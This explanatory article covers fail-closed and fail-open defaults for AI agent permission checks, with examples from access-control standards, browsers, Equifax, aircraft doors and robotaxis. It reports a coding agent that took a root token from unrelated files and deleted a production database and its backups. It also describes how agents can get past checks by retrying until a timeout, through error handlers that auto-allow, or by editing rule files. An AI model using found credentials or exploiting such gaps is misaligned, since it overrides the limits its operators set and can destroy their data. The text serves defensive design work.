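# Fail-closed and fail-open defaults for AI agents at a permission boundary

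## Permission boundaries and the ways an agent can meet one

When an AI agent attempts something it has no clear permission to do, the software around it needs a rule for what happens next. The designer has to choose that rule before the run starts, because the attempt may happen when nobody is watching. Engineers call a default fail-closed if a broken permission check stops the action, and fail-open if it lets the action run. An agent can also reach the limit of its permissions without a broken check, and the software can respond in ways other than stopping the action.

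An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) chooses actions and other software carries them out. Typical jobs include booking travel, managing calendars and writing code (Sharma and Grossman, 2026, *AC4A*). An agent that writes software repeats a cycle of planning, invoking tools, observing the results and revising (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*).

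A model cannot access a file or a database directly. It makes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as "deploy" with the service "payments" and the environment "production". A surrounding program carries out the call, and a permission check takes place before it does.

A permission boundary separates what an agent may do on its own from what needs further authority. Pegasus AI Studio, a web gateway through which scientists run computations on shared machines, has a fairly typical one. Its agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. They need the user's approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. They also need approval each time they submit a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

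### Rules, sandboxes and instructions

Designers usually set the boundary with three kinds of rule, which Docker defines in *Permissions*, a manual page for its agent software. An allow rule lets a matching call run at once. An ask rule holds the call until a person confirms it. A deny rule blocks the call and returns an error to the agent. The rules match on the tool and its arguments, so a user can allow every shell command that begins with "ls" (which lists files) and deny every command that begins with "sudo" (which runs a command with administrator privileges). Docker's software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so someone who allows all shell commands in the configuration file and adds an ask rule there for one of them will never be asked to confirm that command.

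Rules of this kind check the call itself, not what it sets off. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give two examples. A rule that bars the file-reading tool from a user's private keys does not stop a shell command that prints the same file, and a rule against the deletion command "rm -rf" does not match a script that deletes files. A sandbox works at a lower level and limits what the agent can touch, whereas ask rules determine when it must ask. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to a process and everything that process starts, for instance by restricting which folders they can write to or their access to the network.

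An enforced boundary is a limit that the software imposes, while a stated boundary exists only in what someone has told the agent, such as a sentence in its instructions. A stated boundary is weaker than an enforced one. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that instructions shape what the model tries to do but have no effect on what the software allows.

### An overnight run

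Suppose an engineer leaves an agent running overnight with a short list of chores, including deleting stale test data. While the engineer is asleep, the agent sends the delete command and the database rejects its credential. A configuration file in a nearby folder contains another token, a string of characters that grants access to whoever presents it. Nobody has told the agent whether it may use that token.

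A similar incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the founder's account. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it met a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found a token with root-level powers and deleted the company's production database. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* adds that a single call to the hosting provider removed both the database and its volume-level backups. The agent in the overnight example can see a token but has not used it.

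### Four events behind one error

The engineer might later describe the night as "a permissions problem", which could mean any of four things.

An agent can easily meet a permission boundary in four ways in one night. First, the database may check the credential against its policy and reject it. Second, the check may return no decision because the service that verifies credentials has crashed. The agent sees an error in both cases, but after a crash nobody has decided whether to allow the deletion. Third, the agent may send the engineer a question and get no reply. Fourth, there may be no rule about the token in the file, because whoever wrote the rules thought about databases and shell commands but not about credentials found in folders.

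Access-control engineers have long distinguished some of these cases. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard from an industry body, divides the work between a decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which lets the request through or stops it. The decision point can return Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (the evaluation failed) or NotApplicable (no policy matched). The draft defines how a basic enforcement point behaves on Permit and Deny but not on Indeterminate or NotApplicable, so whoever builds one has to choose what it does in those cases. ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), an edition of the standard ACAL descends from, lists "deny-biased" and "permit-biased" enforcement points as well as the basic one.

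A failure can also go unnoticed because it produces no error. Suppose a policy forbids deleting any record labelled "production", and the service that supplies the labels returns nothing. By default, the ACAL draft treats a missing attribute as an empty list, so the prohibition doesn't match and a broader rule may permit the deletion. If the policy writer has marked the label as required, the result is Indeterminate instead, and the failure can be detected.

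A single system may treat a missing rule in two ways. AC4A, a research prototype that controls what agents can reach in applications and on web pages, relies on each application to work out which permissions a call needs. For calls that the application does not recognise, Sharma and Grossman describe a conservative option of requiring permissions so broad that most agents cannot make the call. On web pages, by contrast, an element that no rule mentions needs no permission and stays visible to the agent. They give the reason that most of a page is headings, logos and navigation. However, a sensitive field that someone forgot to list would also stay visible.

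None of ACAL's four results means "ask a person". Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, builds that in. Faramesh is a control layer that sits between an agent's reasoning and the systems it acts on, and it returns one of three decisions:

- PERMIT, and the action runs.
- DENY, and it does not.
- DEFER, and the action waits for something further, such as a person's approval.

Fatmi writes the decision as d = Eval(A, P, S), where A is the proposed action in a standard form, P is the set of policies in force and S is the state of the system. When a person approves an action, the approval changes S and the software evaluates the action again. The result can still be DENY if, for example, someone tightened the policy between the request and the approval.

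A deferral can end when a timer runs out, but not every design includes a timer. This matters when the engineer who could answer is asleep. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines several kinds of waiting. "Defer" waits for a condition until a deadline, after which the software evaluates the case again. "Pause" can have a timeout, after which execution resumes, but without one it can last indefinitely. "Escalate" sends the decision to a person or another higher authority, and the agent continues only when an answer arrives. Its definition includes no timeout or deadline, so the agent can wait forever unless the designer adds one.

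### Four responses

The software can respond to any of these events in four basic ways, and each would give the overnight run a different morning.

An agent that halts stops the whole run. It leaves the test data in place and the remaining chores undone, and the engineer finds a stopped process and an error message.

An agent that asks for permission suspends the action until a person answers. If it requests approval for a deletion at two o'clock and an engineer approves it at eight, the deletion happens six hours late.

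In a refuse-and-continue design, the system blocks the one action, returns an error to the agent, and lets the run go on. The agent moves to its next task, and the test data is still intact in the morning. However, the agent is still running and can still read the file that contains the token.

An agent that proceeds and records runs the action and logs it for later review. Here the database has rejected the agent's own credential, so the agent has to use the other token to proceed. The deletion goes through with whatever permissions that token carries, and the engineer learns about it afterwards from the log.

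Real products combine these approaches. AC4A has four modes for responding to a denial. The user's choice goes into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission and, where it can, names the access that failed. In Skip mode, it proposes a workaround that avoids the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. In Infer mode, a language model drafts the missing permission, which takes effect only if the user approves it. In YOLO mode, the system both drafts and grants the permission, while the agent retries until it gets through.

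Ask and Infer are both versions of asking, Skip comes closest to refusing and continuing, and YOLO is proceeding with a record. No mode halts the run. Sharma and Grossman say YOLO offers no security beyond the log entry. They would use it only where auditing is enough, or in experiments to see how often an agent could have managed without a person.

AC4A's design assumes that the agent is untrustworthy, yet the mode is an instruction to that same agent. The block itself is an enforced boundary, so an agent in Skip mode that ignores its instructions still cannot open the calendar it was trying to reach. The request to look for a harmless workaround, or to ask the user, is only a stated boundary, which the agent could ignore.

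Faramesh has its own way to proceed and record, a "shadow mode" in which the software evaluates each action and logs the decision without enforcing it. Fatmi points out that a log of actions alone is not enough to determine why an action ran. An engineer who reads "02:04, 3,000 rows deleted" cannot tell whether a policy permitted the deletion, a policy was missing or too loose, a person approved it, or the enforcement failed.

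### A default for each event

The four events carry different information, so a single response doesn't suit them all, though it would be simpler. A refusal is a decision about this action, so repeating the request achieves nothing until someone changes the permission. A crashed check gives no information about the action and may recover within a minute, but until then it affects every call that depends on it. A missing rule will keep causing the same problem until someone writes the rule. When a question goes unanswered, the default can't be to ask, because the agent has already asked. Any design that asks therefore needs another response for when nobody answers.

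Sharma and Grossman treat denials as a normal part of operation, since agents explore and users grant permissions late. Halting the run on every denial will therefore stop many runs, while halts caused by a crashed check may be rare.

Faramesh has explicit defaults for breakdowns. If the control layer crashes or times out, the result is DENY. If the network between the agent and the control layer fails, the result is DENY or DEFER, depending on configuration. In a test on one machine, all 200 trials with a timeout or a kill switch ended in DENY or DEFER. A missing policy also results in DENY.

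Docker's software gives the absence of a rule a setting of its own. It labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and when no rule matches, a "safety mode" decides:

| Mode | Safe call | Destructive call | Unknown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

The restricted mode is for runs with no person present to answer. Docker describes it as fail-closed, but it determines what happens when no rule covers a call, not when the check itself breaks. "Default deny" would be a more exact name, because the mode refuses any call that no rule allows, except those labelled safe. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a similar setting called "dontAsk", which denies calls that no rule settles. Normally, those calls go to an approval step.

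In the overnight run, with no special rules in place, restricted mode would refuse and continue, meaning it would deny the delete command without asking and return an error, and the agent would carry on. The agent could still read the token in the configuration file, because read-only tools count as safe. A shell command that presented the token to the database would not be on the safe list, so the software would deny it too.

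In restricted mode, the software prompts only when the user has set an ask rule for the session itself rather than in a configuration file. If an engineer sets such a rule and goes home for the night, any prompt that appears will stay on the screen until they return.

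## Failing closed and failing open

People often call a default-deny policy "fail-closed", as Docker does, partly because of the name that one design principle has carried since 1975.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Everyone starts with no access, and the rules list the conditions under which someone gets it. The opposite design starts with full access and lists what to refuse.

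Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons to deny access by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some of the objects in it, and an overlooked object is safer if nobody can reach it. Second, a programming error in a system that grants access by permission tends to refuse access, which users notice quickly, while an error in a system that works by exclusion tends to allow access and may stay hidden in normal use. For example, if a clerk misspells a name on the list of people allowed into a building, the guard turns that person away, the person complains, and the clerk corrects the list. Nobody complains when the guard admits someone whose name was misspelled on a list of people to keep out.

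The "failure" in the name is therefore mostly a mistake by a designer or programmer, and the principle recommends default deny. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, bears more directly on breakdowns. Under it, Saltzer and Schroeder require a check of authority for every access to every object, including while a system is starting up, recovering or shutting down. A system that lets actions through unchecked while its permission service is down breaks that rule, even if its policy is strict the rest of the time.

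### A default-deny system that fails open

The two properties can come apart inside a single function:

```
function may_run(action):
    try:
        rules = load_rules()
        for rule in rules:
            if rule matches action:
                return rule.decision
        return DENY       # no rule matched: default deny
    except any error:
        return ALLOW      # the check broke: fail open
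```

When the rules file works, this function refuses any action that no rule mentions. But if the file is missing, the disk is full, or a typo in one rule crashes the matching step, control jumps to the last line and every action runs, including those that a rule explicitly denies. A reviewer who reads only the policy would miss this and call the function safe. Changing the last line to return DENY makes the function fail closed without altering the policy.

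Conversely, a permissive policy can fail closed. An example is a blocklist that allows every command except a few named ones, but refuses all commands when the list won't load.

*Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026) describes a handler like the one above, found in gptme, an AI agent that can run shell commands and write files. A code editor connected to gptme can control which tools the agent uses, so gptme asks the editor for permission before each tool call. In three places, the code that sent the request caught any error, logged a warning that ended in "auto-allowing", and returned True. A network timeout, a garbled reply or a dropped connection therefore counted as approval. If the editor's side went down mid-run, the agent went from supervised to unrestricted, and the only sign of the change was a line in the log.

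The fix was to return False in those places. It also renamed an existing automated test, "test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows", so that the name ends in "denies". The test's original name suggests that somebody had deliberately chosen to allow the action when an error occurred, and had written the test to preserve that behaviour.

gptme still allows everything when nobody has configured a permission server, which Bob defends as backward compatibility. That is a reasonable choice for a user who never asked for supervision. It does make the distinction between "no server configured" and "server configured but broken" matter a great deal, because a damaged settings file could turn the second situation into the first.

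Something similar happened in another agent program, which kept its permissions in a file that included a list of tools the agent must never use. When the file was malformed, the program discarded the error and carried on with an empty set of permissions. Because that set contained no prohibitions, the forbidden tools became available again, and the user got no notice. This illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's reason. If the file had listed only the tools the agent may use, the same error would have blocked all of them, and the user would have noticed quickly. A fix proposed on GitHub by the developer michaelneale makes the program stop with a message that names the damaged file, rather than keep running and refuse calls one at a time.

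### The same door, safe or secure

Locksmiths call an electric door lock fail-safe if it opens when the power goes out, and fail-secure if it stays locked. "Safe" refers to the people inside, who may have to escape a fire, and "secure" to whatever the door protects. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for a default that refuses access, so the term can mean opposite things to a locksmith and a programmer. "Fail closed" can be confusing too, since an electrician's closed circuit lets current through.

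If a fire cuts the power to a stockroom door, a worker inside needs it to open, but the owner wants it to stay shut to anyone in the street, so neither default is right for both of them. Builders usually treat the two directions separately. The door stays locked from the outside, and a mechanical bar opens it from the inside without power. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with an emergency exit of this kind, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

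A designer can sometimes do the same for an agent by giving different actions different defaults. When the permission check is down, the agent might still be able to cancel a payment it has queued but not send a new one. This approach has limits where refusing an action is itself dangerous. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that security designers have always read the 1975 principle as "deny access", and that this may no longer be enough once the computer is part of a car or a plane. For an agent that deletes test data or sends invoices, a refusal rarely hurts anyone, so denying access is usually both the safe and the secure default.

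### An attacker can choose the moment

The main argument against failing open concerns people who want the check to fail. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The check exists to stop somebody from running an action that the rules forbid.
2. When the check gives no answer, the action runs anyway.
3. The person it is meant to stop can prevent it from answering, or can tell when it is down and wait for that.
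4. So the forbidden action runs whenever that person wants it to.

If the premises hold, the check gives no protection against that person, and making it more reliable doesn't help. Some simple arithmetic makes this clearer. Let *p* be the share of the time that the check is down by accident, and let *a* be the share of forbidden actions that come from someone able to break it. If the remaining attempts fall at random times, the share of forbidden actions that get through a fail-open check is

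*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

Suppose a fail-open check is down for one minute in a thousand. With no capable attackers, one forbidden action in a thousand gets through, which many organisations would accept. If 5% of the attempts come from people who can break the check, about 51 in a thousand get through. Eliminating all accidental downtime would only reduce that to 50.

Failing closed prevents an attacker who can break the check from running the forbidden action, but the attacker can still stop everybody's work. Saltzer and Schroeder counted that as a security violation in its own right, under the name "unauthorized denial of use". For most actions worth protecting, an outage is still better than letting the forbidden action run, partly because people notice an outage.

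The premise most open to dispute is that the attacker can stop the check from responding. This depends on where the check is placed and what the attacker already controls. Web browsers provide a long-running test of this premise.

### Browsers and revoked certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site. The authority can then revoke the certificate, but the browser has to find out that it was revoked. For years browsers did this by asking the authority live, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer arrives, the browser can fail closed by rejecting the certificate ("hard-fail") or fail open by accepting it ("soft-fail").

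Browsers chose soft-fail for good reasons, which Google engineer Adam Langley described on his blog, ImperialViolet, in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Hotel and airport networks often require a login on a secure page while blocking every other address, including the authority's servers. A hard-fail browser could not open the login page, so its user could never get online. Hard-fail would also have made each authority's server a single point of failure. Langley added in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), also on ImperialViolet, that attackers could then take down many websites by flooding one OCSP service with traffic.

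Langley nevertheless concluded that soft-fail checks were worthless against attack. To use a stolen key, a thief must intercept traffic between the user and the site. Someone running a fake Wi-Fi access point can do this, as can an internet provider or a state that controls the cables into a country. Any of them can also block the browser's request to the certificate authority, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works almost all the time but fails during an attack, when it is needed.

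The browser case is unusually clear because the network position an attacker needs to use the stolen key also lets them block the query, so breaking the check takes no extra skill.

GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* objects that not every attacker is well positioned, and that soft-fail is good enough against those who aren't. For example, an attacker who hijacks a website's DNS entry may be able to intercept traffic to the site but not to the certificate authority, so the revocation query gets through. ImperialViolet has two answers. The attacker can save a signed "still valid" response from before the revocation and present it with the certificate, since such responses usually last for days. Or the attacker can use control of the site to obtain a new certificate, which nobody has revoked yet. Both answers seem right, but either attack would also defeat a hard-fail check, so they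 are reasons to doubt live revocation checking in general, not failing open specifically.

The objection does succeed in a related case that Langley raised, where a computer checks the signature on a program that arrived by email. The attacker can send the email without intercepting anything. If the computer also checks whether the signer's certificate is still valid, the attacker needs a way to block that check too, which is much harder than sending an email. The soft-fail check is therefore worth having, even though it can fail open.

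#### What replaced the live check

Browser makers did not switch to hard-fail in response. In 2012 Langley announced a plan for Chrome to drop most live checks and push a list of revoked certificates to each browser through its update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. However, Chrome's list leaves out most revocations. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent versions of the list contained about 35,000 of four million, or roughly 1%.

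Firefox now keeps a compressed local list of all revoked certificates that appear in the public logs of issued certificates. It updates the list every 12 hours, which uses about 300 kB of data a day. Mozilla enabled this for all desktop users in version 137. In version 142, it dropped live queries for the most basic type of certificate, which confirms only control of a domain name. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) tested the main browsers in April 2026 and found that Safari still made live queries.

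The live services are also disappearing. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, after a peak of about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular address was visiting. So the attacker argument was only one of several reasons for the change. The live checks were also slow, and Mozilla found that they delayed the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds.

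Langley also favoured certificates that last only a few days. The site has to keep renewing its certificate, and the authority can revoke it by no longer renewing it. This system fails closed without a live check, because a lost connection to the authority can't extend a certificate past its end date. It also tolerates short outages, since a site with three days left on its certificate can wait out a six-hour server outage. Let's Encrypt is moving from 90-day certificates to 45-day ones. APNIC doubts that this achieves much, because attackers now complete a compromise in minutes.

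Both replacements apply fairly directly to agents. A permission service on another machine resembles the live query, because a network fault or anyone who controls the network can block it. If the agent's host keeps a local copy of the rules, as Firefox does, fewer failures require a choice between failing open and failing closed, but a newly withdrawn permission keeps working until the next update. A credential that expires after an hour limits how long that can last.

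### Equifax

In 2017 attackers stole the personal information of about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a known flaw in the software behind a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. On 10 March, two days after a government security team publicised the flaw, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found it. *Data Protection*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates the theft itself from 13 May. Over 76 days, the attackers ran about 9,000 database queries, found stored passwords that opened 48 more databases, and took the data out in small pieces over encrypted connections.

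Equifax had an inspection device that should have helped to catch the attackers. It decrypted traffic to and from the website so that other systems could search it for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid certificate to decrypt the traffic, and Equifax had let that certificate expire. According to the staff report of the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, quoted in the forum post *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, the device by default let web traffic continue to the site when its certificate had expired. The traffic passed through still encrypted, and the detection systems behind the device couldn't read it.

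The sources disagree about how long this lasted. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. The House report gives 19 months, but it counts to the discovery of the breach on 29 July 2017, as the sentence quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report* shows. The two and a half months between the start of the attack and its discovery therefore account for part of the difference.

That doesn't account for all of it. The House report says the certificate expired on 31 January 2016, about fifteen and a half months before the attack began and almost eighteen months before anyone noticed it. (The 19-month figure probably comes from counting January 2016 and July 2017 as whole months.) GAO's figure of ten months before the attack would put the expiry in July 2016, more than five months later. The House date is better supported, because the committee's staff took a specific day from documents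 they had obtained, whereas GAO gives a rounded figure in a passage that relies on what Equifax officials said. On either account, the device had been letting traffic through uninspected for most of a year before the theft started.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers caused the certificate to expire or even knew that it had, though the Equifax breach is often told as a story about attackers defeating a check. The case supports Saltzer and Schroeder's older argument about errors that stay hidden. The website kept working, so no customer complained. If the device had blocked traffic instead, the website would have gone down the day the certificate expired, and someone would very likely have renewed it within hours. An administrator replaced the certificate in July 2017 and recognised signs of an intrusion once inspection resumed. Equifax took the website offline the next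 day.

The problem at Equifax extended beyond one device. The company had more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). If all of them had failed closed, Equifax would have had a long series of outages and a strong incentive to keep track of its certificates.

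A certificate is designed to fail closed, since it stops being valid on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. At Equifax, the certificate was in a device that failed open, so inspection stopped altogether when the certificate expired. An engineer therefore can't establish how an agent's permission check fails by examining each part separately. Bob recommends testing this directly by killing the permission server during a run and seeing whether the agent stops.

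### When accidents are the main concern

Designers who prefer to fail open argue that most breakdowns are ordinary faults, such as dropped packets and server restarts, rather than attacks. If each fault blocks legitimate work, failing closed can do more harm in a year than the attacks it prevents would. For example, when the service that checks requests to Google Cloud crashed in June 2025, customers around the world lost access to products that were otherwise working.

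Bob answers that if a permission system fails often enough for this to matter, the designer should fix its reliability instead. This is good advice for a check on the same machine as the agent, but less convincing for one that depends on a network or an outside company, where the designer may not be able to fix the problem.

A check can reasonably fail open when nobody who wants the forbidden action can cause the breakdown or profit from waiting for it, and when the actions that slip through do little damage. Saltzer and Schroeder made nearly the same distinction. They called mechanisms that prevent accidental mistakes "often essential", even if a user can deliberately get around them, but warned against relying on them where somebody may attack systematically. Suppose a check warns an agent when its file edits would overwrite a colleague's recent changes, and version control can restore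 any earlier copy. If the check is down for ten minutes, the worst likely result is that somebody has to restore a file, so it can reasonably fail open.

Few permission checks on agents are like that. An attacker may have planted instructions in the web pages and emails that an agent reads, so the source of a forbidden action can be hostile even when the user and the developer are not. Some agents can also affect the check, for example because they have permission to edit the file that holds the rules or to stop the process that applies them.

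An agent can get past a fail-open check unintentionally by retrying. If each request independently has a chance *p* of timing out, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of requests time out, an agent that repeats a refused call 70 times has about an even chance of running it. A person would probably give up long before that, but an unattended agent can make 70 attempts in a few minutes. A designer who relies on failures being rare also has to limit retries or have the software record refusals so that a later timeout can't overturn them.

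## Safe states: when stopping is safe and when it is not

Failing closed is a good default only if stopping does little harm. Safety engineers therefore look for a safe state, one that a system can stay in without causing harm. In a fail-safe design, a breakdown puts the system into that state. A designer who can't identify a safe state can't make the system fail-safe, whether the permission check fails open or closed.

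### Trains and aircraft

A stationary train is usually in a safe state, so railway engineers have arranged for most faults to stop the train. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off. If a hose splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and the brakes go on by themselves. In an old semaphore signal, a cable holds the arm at "clear", and if the cable snaps, the arm drops under its own weight to "danger". Both devices need steady pressure or tension to let the train move, so losing it stops the train. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains as early as 1893.

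An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, because it can't stop where it is. Engineers instead make it fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. For example, they fit more than one engine, and they install some instruments in threes, with a computer that compares the readings. If one reading differs from the other two, the computer discards it. If a second instrument then fails, the computer can detect that the remaining two readings disagree but not which one is right, so it switches that function off and the pilots fly without it.

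Many systems are safe to stop only under certain conditions. A burning train should leave the tunnel before it stops. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops abruptly.

### A cockpit door with several defaults

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors on airliners. A door that nobody can open from the cabin keeps hijackers out, but it also keeps the cabin crew out if the pilots lose consciousness. The Airbus A320's door has a different default for each situation, which BEA (2016), the French air accident investigator, described in its report on Germanwings flight 9525:

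| Event | What the door does |
|---|---|
| Someone enters the ordinary code and the pilots don't respond | Stays locked |
| Someone enters the emergency code and the pilots don't respond for 15 seconds | Unlocks for five seconds, then locks again |
| A pilot moves the switch to LOCK | Stays locked, with the keypad disabled for five minutes |
| The locking system loses power | Unlocks but stays closed |

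If the pilots don't respond to the ordinary code, the cockpit door stays locked, because they may be busy. The door opens if they don't respond to the emergency code during 15 seconds of continuous buzzing, because they are then more likely to be unconscious. A pilot's refusal overrides either code, presumably because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal one. Each new use of LOCK restarts the five-minute period, so a pilot can keep the door shut indefinitely.

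On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit at cruising altitude. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Less than four minutes later, the buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded. The cockpit recorder then picked up interphone calls, knocking and, near the end, violent blows on the door, but the co-pilot kept it locked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

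BEA found no fault in the aircraft's systems. The door's designers had planned for an attacker in the cabin and for unconscious pilots, but not for a pilot who was awake and wanted to crash. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," BEA wrote. It considered several alternatives, such as fingerprint readers and moving the door to put the toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them. Each weakened security or added cost for little gain, and BEA judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat.

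The cockpit door is a useful model for an agent's approval request, because both need a default for when nobody answers. The door unlocks after an unanswered emergency code because the silence is evidence that something is wrong in the cockpit. When an approval request goes unanswered at two in the morning, the silence is only evidence that the engineer is asleep, which is no reason to grant the request. A designer who copies the door's 15-second timer without the reasoning behind it will build a check that fails open whenever the engineer is asleep.

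### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, and the car set off without waiting for anyone. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car stopped after 8.8 seconds because the software detected slipping wheels. The software had not recognised that a person was under the car, and without the wheel slip the car might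 have continued for up to 100 feet.

The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term overstates what the standard behind it requires, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be objectively minimal. Cruise's car was already stationary, and any further movement was the main danger to the woman underneath.

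According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal.

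Staying put also causes problems. Stranded robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets in San Francisco, and Koopman thinks this may have influenced the design. Waymo's cars also blocked streets there during a power cut in December 2025. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. This seems right, because a stopped car is a tolerable hazard for a few seconds and the staff were available within that time. More generally, asking a person works as a default when the person can answer before the current state stops being safe.

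### How many detectors should agree

A system that stops when it detects danger can miss the danger, or it can shut down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Setting a single detector to make one of these errors less often usually makes the other more common, but several detectors that vote can reduce both errors.

Suppose that each detector has a 1% chance of missing a real danger (*m*) and a 1% chance of a spurious trip in a given period (*s*), and that the detectors err independently. If either of two detectors may stop the system, a danger gets through only when both miss it, which has probability *m*², or 0.01%. But a spurious trip of either one causes a shutdown, with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)², or about 2%. If both must agree, the two results swap. With three detectors and a rule that any two can stop the system, the chance of a miss is

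3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ ≈ 0.03%,

and the same formula with *s* gives the chance of a spurious trip.

| Rule | Misses a real danger | Stops for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two may stop | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Both of two must agree | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Lundteigen and Rausand give a general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. If a system stops when any *k* of its *n* detectors trip, at least *n* − *k* + 1 detectors must not trip spuriously for it to keep running. With two of three, that number is also two, so the last row is symmetrical.

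These figures depend heavily on the detectors failing independently. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which draws on failure reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, warns that shared causes can reduce the benefit of redundancy. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects all the detectors at once, the two-of-three system misses about 0.12% of dangers instead of 0.03%, and the either-of-two system about 0.11% instead of 0.01%.

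Shared causes also dominate spurious trips. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for two of three as

6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*T* + *βλ*,

where *λ* is the rate of spurious trips per detector, *T* is the average time to repair one, and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause. If a detector trips spuriously once in ten years, takes a day to repair and has a *β* of 10%, the system trips about once a century, almost entirely because of the second term.

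The same arithmetic applies to permission checks on an agent. A designer might have two language models review each risky action and block it if either objects. If both are copies of the same model or read the same faulty policy file, they will often make the same mistake, so the second review adds much less than the table suggests.

### Spurious trips and restarts

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in its safe state. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out that spurious trips also stop production, put extra stress on the equipment, and make operators lose confidence in the system. Some trips are themselves dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while someone is driving. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that fail-safe designs are particularly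 prone to spurious trips because a failed component or a loss of power also triggers a shutdown.

Ye adds that operators who no longer trust a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. A detector that trips too easily can therefore leave a plant less protected than a slightly less sensitive one would.

After a shutdown, somebody also has to restart the plant. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports in a safety digest that incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That figure comes from property-loss data published in 1992, so it may not describe modern plants well. The digest also cites a 2010 study of refineries, which attributed half of all incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) reports that only three of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated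 since 1998 happened during the startup of continuous equipment, though those three killed 22 people. These figures cover different kinds of incident, so they don't show how much riskier a restart is, but they are all reasons to take special care with it.

The reasons AIChE gives include vague instructions, valves left in the wrong position, pressure to resume production, and operators who are tired from the shutdown and have rarely started the plant before. During startup, operators also run many normally automatic systems by hand (CSB, 2005).

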